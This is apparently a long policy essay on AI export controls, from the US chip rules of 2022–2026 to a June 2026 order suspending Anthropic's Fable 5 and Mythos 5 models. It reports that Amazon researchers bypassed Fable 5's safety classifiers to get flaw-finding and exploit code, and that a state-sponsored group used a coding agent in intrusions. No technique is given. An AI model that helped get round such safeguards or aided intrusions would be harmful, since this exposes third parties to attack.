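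Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) object in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own best models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading companies are foreign-born. They overstate the case, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But locking out even a much smaller share would seriously hurt a country that imposed the ban to stay ahead.

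### Who may publish the weights

Both rationales give a government reason to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model well ahead of all others, because publication would give the model to the rival and everyone else at once. The rationales lead to different policies for a model that only matches what the rival already has. If the United States cares only about denial, it can let an American company publish that model, because China learns little from it. If it cares about nonproliferation, it still has reason to stop publication, because extortion gangs that don't have China's model would download the American one.

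Who publishes a model's weights also matters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the most the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

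This result is bad news for nonproliferation, because anyone with enough hardware can run a published model that sometimes completes an entire intrusion against a weakly defended network. An official who thinks only about denial might still find it reassuring, because the Chinese model was behind. Nonproliferation therefore gives the United States a reason to care about Chinese companies' releases, and to ask Beijing for help with them, even when those releases don't threaten America's lead.

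### Which suppliers have to agree

A restriction works only if other suppliers don't sell what it withholds. Denying something to a rival requires the agreement of the other suppliers able to serve that rival, but not of the rival itself. For chips, there are few such suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as the producers on whose cooperation American controls rely. It calls those controls the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime", although it describes their main aim as limiting what adversaries, particularly China, can buy or build. An arrangement among friendly suppliers against a named buyer is closer to CoCom than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

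Nonproliferation requires every capable supplier to take part, including the rival, because one that sells to anyone can undo the others' restrictions. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warned in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The day after the June 2026 order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. Soon afterwards, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Graylin and Rosenwasser report. The order did not create these competitors, since no company develops a model that quickly, but it gave them a selling point.

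Mark Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, accepts denying advanced capabilities to strategic rivals but opposes "the throttling of access for everyone else". He argues that customers who cannot buy from American companies will turn to competitors and often stay with them. This argument is strong when a competitor sells something about as good. Refusing Brazil a model to keep it from China makes no sense if China sells Brazil an equivalent. The argument is weaker for a capability that only one or two companies have, because customers cannot get it elsewhere, and each month without a substitute limits how many actors hold it.

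The rival may also restrict its own exports. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding forty technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. The proposal would ban fourteen of these exports outright and require licences for the other twenty-six, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The article describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. It is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

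If the United States and China each kept their best models at home for advantage, fewer actors would have them, much as if the two had agreed on nonproliferation. But without an agreement, either could start selling its models whenever it saw more profit or influence in doing so.

### How long it should last

A policy of denial lasts as long as the lead it protects. If withholding chips delays a rival's logistics-planning system by two years, the benefit is that two-year delay, which the government can try to extend by also restricting the next generation of chips.

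Nonproliferation of a fixed capability has no such natural end. It has to continue until the capability stops being dangerous. For the flaw-finder, that might mean until it has checked the world's important software and the owners have fixed the flaws it found. For pathogen design the wait could be much longer, because nobody can update human immune systems the way they update software. Risk accumulates even with only a few holders. Five holders, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk, reach a combined risk of 39.5 per cent after ten years, the same as fifty holders in one year.

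Toner would instead use restrictions to gain time. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During that period, governments and companies can build defensive tools, stockpile protective equipment or train the people who run power grids. She supports limited nonproliferation to lengthen the buffer but opposes indefinite nonproliferation, which she expects to become ineffective and oppressive. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend adaptation, partly because restrictions block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

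Toner admits that the buffer could be too short or the defences too hard to build. She also thinks many people who advocate nonproliferation mean something close to her view, since they expect AI to advance so quickly that a delay of a year or two would be very valuable. If so, they could avoid much argument by saying how long the delay should last. Delaying publication of the flaw-finder's weights by two years requires far less surveillance than keeping the same capability from everyone in 2040.

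### When the rival catches up

Once China has its own logistics planner of equal quality, requiring export licences for the American one no longer denies China the capability and only costs American companies sales. The United States might still have reason to withhold chips, because a country with a good model but few chips can run fewer copies of it. It might also restrict the next capability that China lacks. But these are new aims, and officials who keep the old restriction ought to say which one they have in mind.

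If China builds its own flaw-finder instead, one more country has the tool and the total risk rises. There is still reason to keep it from everybody else, but China can now supply it to them. The United States therefore needs China's cooperation more than before, and China has a new reason to cooperate, since criminals and small hostile states with the same tool could attack Chinese banks too. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position when they negotiated the nuclear treaty.

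A new holder of a capability may take years to help stop its spread. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. AI software can spread much faster than nuclear weapons, so even a two- or three-year delay could use up most of the time in which an agreement would help.

### What should trigger a restriction

Governments also need a rule for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, described two approaches shortly after the June order. Under an added-risk trigger, which he calls incremental risk, officials restrict a model if it would let an adversary do materially more than is possible with what is already available elsewhere. Under a capability-based trigger, they restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other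 models have it too.

Hoefer sees a serious case both for exempting capabilities that are available elsewhere and for restricting them anyway. Restricting something that anyone can get elsewhere hurts American companies and allied customers while denying a determined adversary very little. But a government can't retrieve a capability after it has spread, and if officials wait for proof that a model offers something new, they may act too late. Capability-based rules could reach much further, because nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could describe as sensitive.

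The added-risk trigger can serve either rationale, depending on whose existing abilities officials use as the baseline. Suppose that a new American model that finds software flaws is as good as one that Chinese intelligence already uses in secret, and much better than anything a criminal can obtain. The added risk from China is close to zero, so a government interested only in denial has no reason to restrict the model. Nonproliferation would still justify a restriction, because the added risk from criminals is large. An official's claim that a model adds risk is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose abilities are the baseline.

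A capability-based trigger suits nonproliferation better than denial. Nonproliferation tries to stop a fixed capability from spreading, so a rule can name that capability, much as the nuclear export lists set a fixed level of precision for milling machines. For denial, the trigger is too broad. Almost every large model can do some logistics planning, so a rule based on that capability would stop American companies from selling China models that are worse than China's own. Even for nonproliferation, the trigger stops making sense once the capability is available everywhere, because refusing one more copy no longer reduces the number of people who can have it. A sensible rule would therefore include a way to take capabilities off the list.

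A series of small improvements may never set off the added-risk trigger if officials compare each model with the best one already available. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 10 per cent produce a model about 2.6 times as capable as the one before the series began. Officials can catch this gradual growth by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date or with a fixed level of danger, though the rule then starts to look like a capability-based one.

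Opponents of the June order argued mostly about added risk. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic said other available models could do the same things. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States has no unique capabilities to protect. It also said that controls should rest on experience and evidence, as with missiles or chemical weapons, and that no such evidence exists for AI. The last claim is too strong. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it believed to be Chinese, had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers' tools were mostly open source. The case is good evidence that AI can increase the volume of attacks, but much weaker evidence that any one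 restricted model would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

Added risk is also harder to judge. Officials need current knowledge of what models around the world can do, including unpublished ones, and Hoefer asks whether the agencies have the technical capacity for this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, but the government has published no standard that connects its findings to particular restrictions. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards capability-based rules because these are easier to administer. A capability-based rule is therefore only weak evidence that a government restricted a model for nonproliferation, since officials may simply have chosen the test they were able to run.

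### Signs of each rationale

Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of American export controls. She thinks this is partly because politicians could unite behind anything that would hurt China without deciding what it should achieve.

Some features of a rule's design indicate its purpose more clearly than others. Limits on allies are ambiguous because a government may fear either that an ally will leak the capability or that it will become one more holder, so it helps to know what would get the limits lifted. Free use at home is ambiguous when officials had only export law available. The best evidence is a choice that has a downside for the government under the other rationale, such as asking the rival for help or imposing the same limits on its own companies. A rule may also show signs of both rationales,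 or of neither.

| Feature of the rule | Sign of nonproliferation | Sign of denial to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces limits | Everyone who lacks the capability | Named countries and the companies based in them |
| Treatment of allies | Limits remain even for allies with good security | Limits end when an ally proves that nothing will leak |
| Users at home | They face the same limits as foreigners | Citizens have free use; foreign residents may not |
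| Items on the list | Anything above a fixed level of danger, however old | Whatever is better than the rival's own; older items come off |
| Open-weight release | Officials object whoever publishes, including the rival's companies | Officials object only if the rival would gain something new |
| Suppliers who must agree | All capable suppliers, including the rival | Friendly suppliers only |
| Baseline for added risk | What criminals and small states can already get | What the rival can already do |
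| End of the restriction | When defences are ready, or never | When the lead has gone |
| Response when the rival catches up | Officials seek the rival's help in keeping others out | Officials drop the restriction or move it to a newer capability |

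## Which rationale do the US chip controls follow?

The United States has controlled AI chips mainly to deny computing power to China. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to nonproliferation because it limited chip sales to most of the world and restricted exports of model weights. The government never enforced it. The Trump administration has since allowed some chip sales to China and, in November 2026, limited foreign data centres' ability to rent chips to Chinese companies.

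### October 2022: a limit that stays put

Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that US export policy had previously followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced the country to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

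Both approaches are forms of denial, but they produce very different gaps in chip speed. Suppose that chips double in speed with each generation. If the United States always lets its rival buy chips two generations old, the rival's imports stay a quarter as fast as the best. If it instead bars everything faster than today's best chip, the rival's imports will be 1/32 as fast as the best after five generations.

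The October 2022 rule fits denial better than nonproliferation, even though it set a fixed performance limit, which is usually a sign of nonproliferation. The rule applied to sales to China, not to everyone who lacked such chips, and the American lead would grow for as long as officials left the limit in place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to stop China from making its own substitutes. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that the rule barred Americans anywhere from supporting Chinese factories that made certain advanced chips, even if the work involved no goods covered by US export law. An American engineer could still help a Japanese factory make the same chips. American companies could buy as many chips as they liked, and Sullivan did not suggest that chips were dangerous in friendly hands.

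### October 2023: licences for third countries

BIS then found Chinese companies obtaining or using restricted chips through other countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). In October 2023 it began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required them for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, so that a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Dubai.

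According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), officials would presume approval of licences for sales to an ordinary Saudi or Vietnamese buyer and refusal for sales to a Chinese one. This is strong evidence that the controls were meant to deny AI capabilities to a rival, because a government that feared each new holder would not presume approval for dozens of countries. The licences mainly let officials check who was buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same purpose as in 2022, which was to restrict China's military modernisation.

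The presumption of refusal also covered countries that are not American rivals, such as Haiti and the Central African Republic. Their inclusion could reflect a nonproliferation goal of keeping powerful AI out of unstable countries. A simpler explanation is that BIS used an existing list of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes these two along with China, Russia and Iran.

### The Diffusion Rule: limits on friends

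In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced caps on how many they could buy. This middle tier included Israel, India, Singapore and some NATO members, such as Poland.
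- China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries faced near-total refusal.

Customers in the middle tier could still place small orders without a licence. The yearly allowance was about 1,700 advanced chips for each customer.

The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nobody could export these weights to the embargoed countries. In other countries outside the top tier, only companies headquartered in a top-tier country could store them, and only in highly secure data centres, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

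The limits on weights look more like nonproliferation than the limits on chips do. A Polish company with perfect security still could not have stored the weights in Warsaw, although an American or British company could have. If officials had worried only about leaks to China, good security should have been enough. But a middle-tier country could get a higher cap on chips by reaching an understanding with the US government. So a country that could be trusted to keep its chips away from China could have more of them, which fits a policy of denying chips to rivals.

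Even the control on weights was an incomplete form of nonproliferation. It allowed eighteen countries and their companies to hold the most powerful models, and any developer could avoid it by publishing a model's weights.

The official reasons were also mixed. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that countries of concern were using AI for cyberattacks and mass surveillance and trying to undermine American leadership. The administration also wanted to avoid moving the technology offshore and to keep the world's AI on "American rails". This last aim, keeping other countries dependent on American technology, fits neither rationale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a broader aim, closer to nonproliferation, of keeping advanced AI from "malicious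 actors" while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

Some supporters mainly wanted to deny AI capabilities to rivals. In April 2025 Anthropic argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that delaying the Diffusion Rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told GZERO Media (2025) that the rule was "not just about China", but that it might make Chinese smuggling harder.

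Opponents disliked how many friendly buyers the rule restricted. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO that data centres in more than a hundred countries, even those owned by American cloud companies, would have to apply for licences, and that many countries might stop buying American products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, complained instead that the rule covered many mainstream products, including older chips and consumer products, whatever the buyer wanted them for (SIA, 2025).

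American partners and allies also objected to the AI diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration adopted their complaint when it abandoned the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", as TipRanks' *Trump administration rescinds Biden’s AI diffusion rules* (2025) reports.

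The fairness of that complaint depends on whether the caps were meant to prevent diversion or to limit the number of AI powers. In the second case, even a country with honest buyers and good customs officers was in much the same position as countries that must forgo nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration never clearly told the middle tier which purpose the caps served.

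### Selling weaker chips to the rival

In May 2025, just before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, the government announced that it would not enforce them. That left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. A year later, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might already have bought high-end chips without licences by then.

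The administration also changed its mind about selling chips to China itself. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers, but that summer it decided to license them. In January 2026 it opened the way to sales of the much faster H200. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials would judge applications to sell the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

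BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, doubled because each step contains two operations, then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 can do about 989.5 trillion such steps per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory is not too fast.

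An exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay chip deliveries to American customers. Total shipments of a chip model to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS intended these conditions to keep China's computing power from overtaking America's.

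The volume limit matters because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so about 3.4 H200s match one B300. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, which together would have the same TPP as about 147,000 B300s. The H200s would need more electricity and networking to do the same work, so the totals are not quite equivalent. Actual sales may stay far below the limit. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the licensed shipments as limited.

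If the aim is to deny China computing power, the main question is whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese factories can make as many comparable chips as the country wants, selling H200s adds little to China's computing power and takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers. This is the best case for the sales, and it is close to Jensen Huang's argument that China should depend on American designs. If Chinese factories cannot meet demand, most imported chips add to China's computing power.

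Anthropic supported the H20 ban for that second reason. It said in 2025 that Chinese chips nominally competed with American ones on computing power, but that their makers had serious production problems and the chips used much more electricity. It concluded that withholding American chips would have the greatest effect immediately. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia profits from selling chips to China and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

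Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead would rule out selling H200s to China while it lacked an equivalent chip. The older sliding scale could allow the sales, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, are a generation newer than the H200. The administration may therefore still be following the denial rationale, but aiming for a smaller lead.

Nonproliferation gives a different reason to tolerate the sales. China already has advanced AI, so selling it more chips does not create another AI power, whereas selling large numbers to a country that lacks advanced AI might. But Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. If better chips help them train more dangerous models, criminals everywhere may be able to download them. A government worried about this could allow the sales on condition that the buyer tests its models and does not publish dangerous ones.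 The January rule has no such condition, and the exporter's laboratory tests only the chips, not the models trained on them.

One part of the January rule is hard to explain under either rationale. Officials still presume refusal when a Chinese company applies to put H200s in a data centre outside China, so the company has a better chance of approval for Shanghai than for Malaysia. Yet Washington could more easily put pressure on Malaysia than on China if it later wanted the chips switched off.

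### November 2026: renting counts too

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. Chinese AI companies rented capacity in Southeast Asian data centres. Moonshot AI, for instance, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk mentions in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

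BIS announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November 2026, released the text the next day and put it into force on 19 November. Huang had resigned from Nvidia a week before that, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that is suspected of diverting chips to China but denies it. Unusually, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The scandal and trade diplomacy therefore probably explain the timing better than any new view of AI's dangers does.

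The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as an H200, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. The National Law Review gives similar figures for other chips.

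| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | How officials treat direct sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of refusal |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of refusal |

This is a low limit for training a frontier model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights. The same chips could train much smaller models, or run existing ones for many customers.

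A data centre company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster across several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked" sites that share their work. A Chinese customer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected companies, but would struggle to train one large model on them.

Exporters must now obtain information about how a data centre screens its users, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control those users. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also cover an apparently acceptable customer, such as a Singaporean company, that trains models for a Chinese company. BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, treats this as computing power provided "for" the Chinese company.

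The licence requirement can also apply long after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. An exception covers computing used only to recommend products or content, as in shopping and video apps, if the exporter reports it. The exception does not cover computing for systems that generate new content.

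Licences for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries that BIS considers diversion risks will depend partly on how well each country runs its export controls and cooperates with American enforcement, according to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

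Nearly all of this indicates denial. A data centre in Brazil can get a licence more easily if Brazil stops chips from reaching China, and one in France needs no licence under the new limit if it has no customers from the restricted countries. Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) connects the restrictions to concern about AI in hacking and bioweapon design. That concern may have helped win support for the rule. But BIS says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, and a French company can use the same chips to train a model with the same dangerous skills.

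The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. This removed the part of the chip controls that most resembled nonproliferation. The administration kept older controls aimed at China and extended them to rented computing.

BIS may not have had the legal power to do this. It had supported a bill in Congress that would let it control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bill passed the House but has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies to report past violations. Morrison Foerster call such claims "contestable". The new rule is open for public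 comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the limit or the customer checks.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and of interfering in Chinese trade with other countries. Singapore was more cautious and said it was studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

The new restriction does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. As written, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting a thousand H100s in Virginia, although a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence to provide the same service. This gap makes little sense if the only aim is to deny China computing power. American officials could more easily monitor a data centre in Virginia or order it to cut off a customer, but the gap more likely exists because BIS was working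 with a law about exports.

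## What did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restrict, and why?

Five months before the rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models whose weights stayed with their developer. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Americans could still use both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Because it had sent the order as a private letter, outsiders had to infer its purpose from leaked copies, officials' remarks and Anthropic's account.

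### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public and had much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to give customers the model's general skill at coding and research without its skill at breaking into other people's systems.

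Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

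At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about ten that night.

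The order applied inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence too. Many of its customers had built Claude into their internal tools, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a customer's foreign employee might use a controlled model through such a tool without anyone noticing.

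### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. The company says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

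He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reports, but did not explain what that meant. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about new bypasses and set aside computing power for government testing.

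Mythos 5 did not become generally available. After the legal controls ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to its remaining American and international partners.

### Two legal grounds and a worldwide ban

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

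- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an expert whom Reuters consulted for Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A provision of the export regulations covers military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

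The military-intelligence provision exists to deny things to the spies of particular states, yet the order covered foreigners worldwide. British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to the British MP Al Carns, and they lost it along with everyone else. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use of these models, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear.

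The risk of diversion could explain part of the mismatch. A ban limited to users in China would miss a Chinese intelligence officer who opened an account through a front company in Frankfurt or Seoul. But he could also use a front company in Chicago, and the order did not restrict American users.

The power over emerging technologies does not depend on a list of hostile countries, so it could more easily justify a worldwide rule, but the act requires an interagency and public-notice process. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had issued (S&P Global, 2026).

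Officials call this an "is-informed" letter because the department uses it to inform one company of a licence requirement that does not appear in the published rules. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. In June it seems to have used its broad power over emerging technology through a letter that is quick and private but meant for narrower cases.

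### Why treating use of a model as an export was new

An exporter normally gives something to a foreign customer, such as a machine, a file or a technical explanation. A Fable customer in Toronto types a request and receives an answer, but the weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud provider controls. Hoefer asked whether the export was supposed to be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

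The Diffusion Rule had restricted transfers of weights. The June order went further by restricting use of a model even when its weights did not move. But BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown cites, that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also be largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to restrict remote access.

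The legal definition of "technology" posed another difficulty. It covers information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. The drawings for a milling machine qualify because a factory needs them to make the machine. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to make or use.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the nonprofit LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan suggest that the order might also have failed a free-speech challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. That argument is weaker for Fable 5 than it was for encryption programs, because Anthropic never published the model's code or weights.

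### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

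Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a model over the internet is an export. Officials can argue again that it is, and Anthropic's customers don't know whether a court would agree.

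### A reported way round the safeguards

Officials most often explained the order by citing concerns about safeguards. If anyone could get round Fable's classifiers, the public would have access to hacking skills that Anthropic had meant to reserve for a few defenders, which is a nonproliferation concern. Kessler reasoned similarly when he told Congress that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call.

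Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

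Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It mentioned the flaws in its statement on the night of the order but didn't acknowledge the exploit code until 30 June. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

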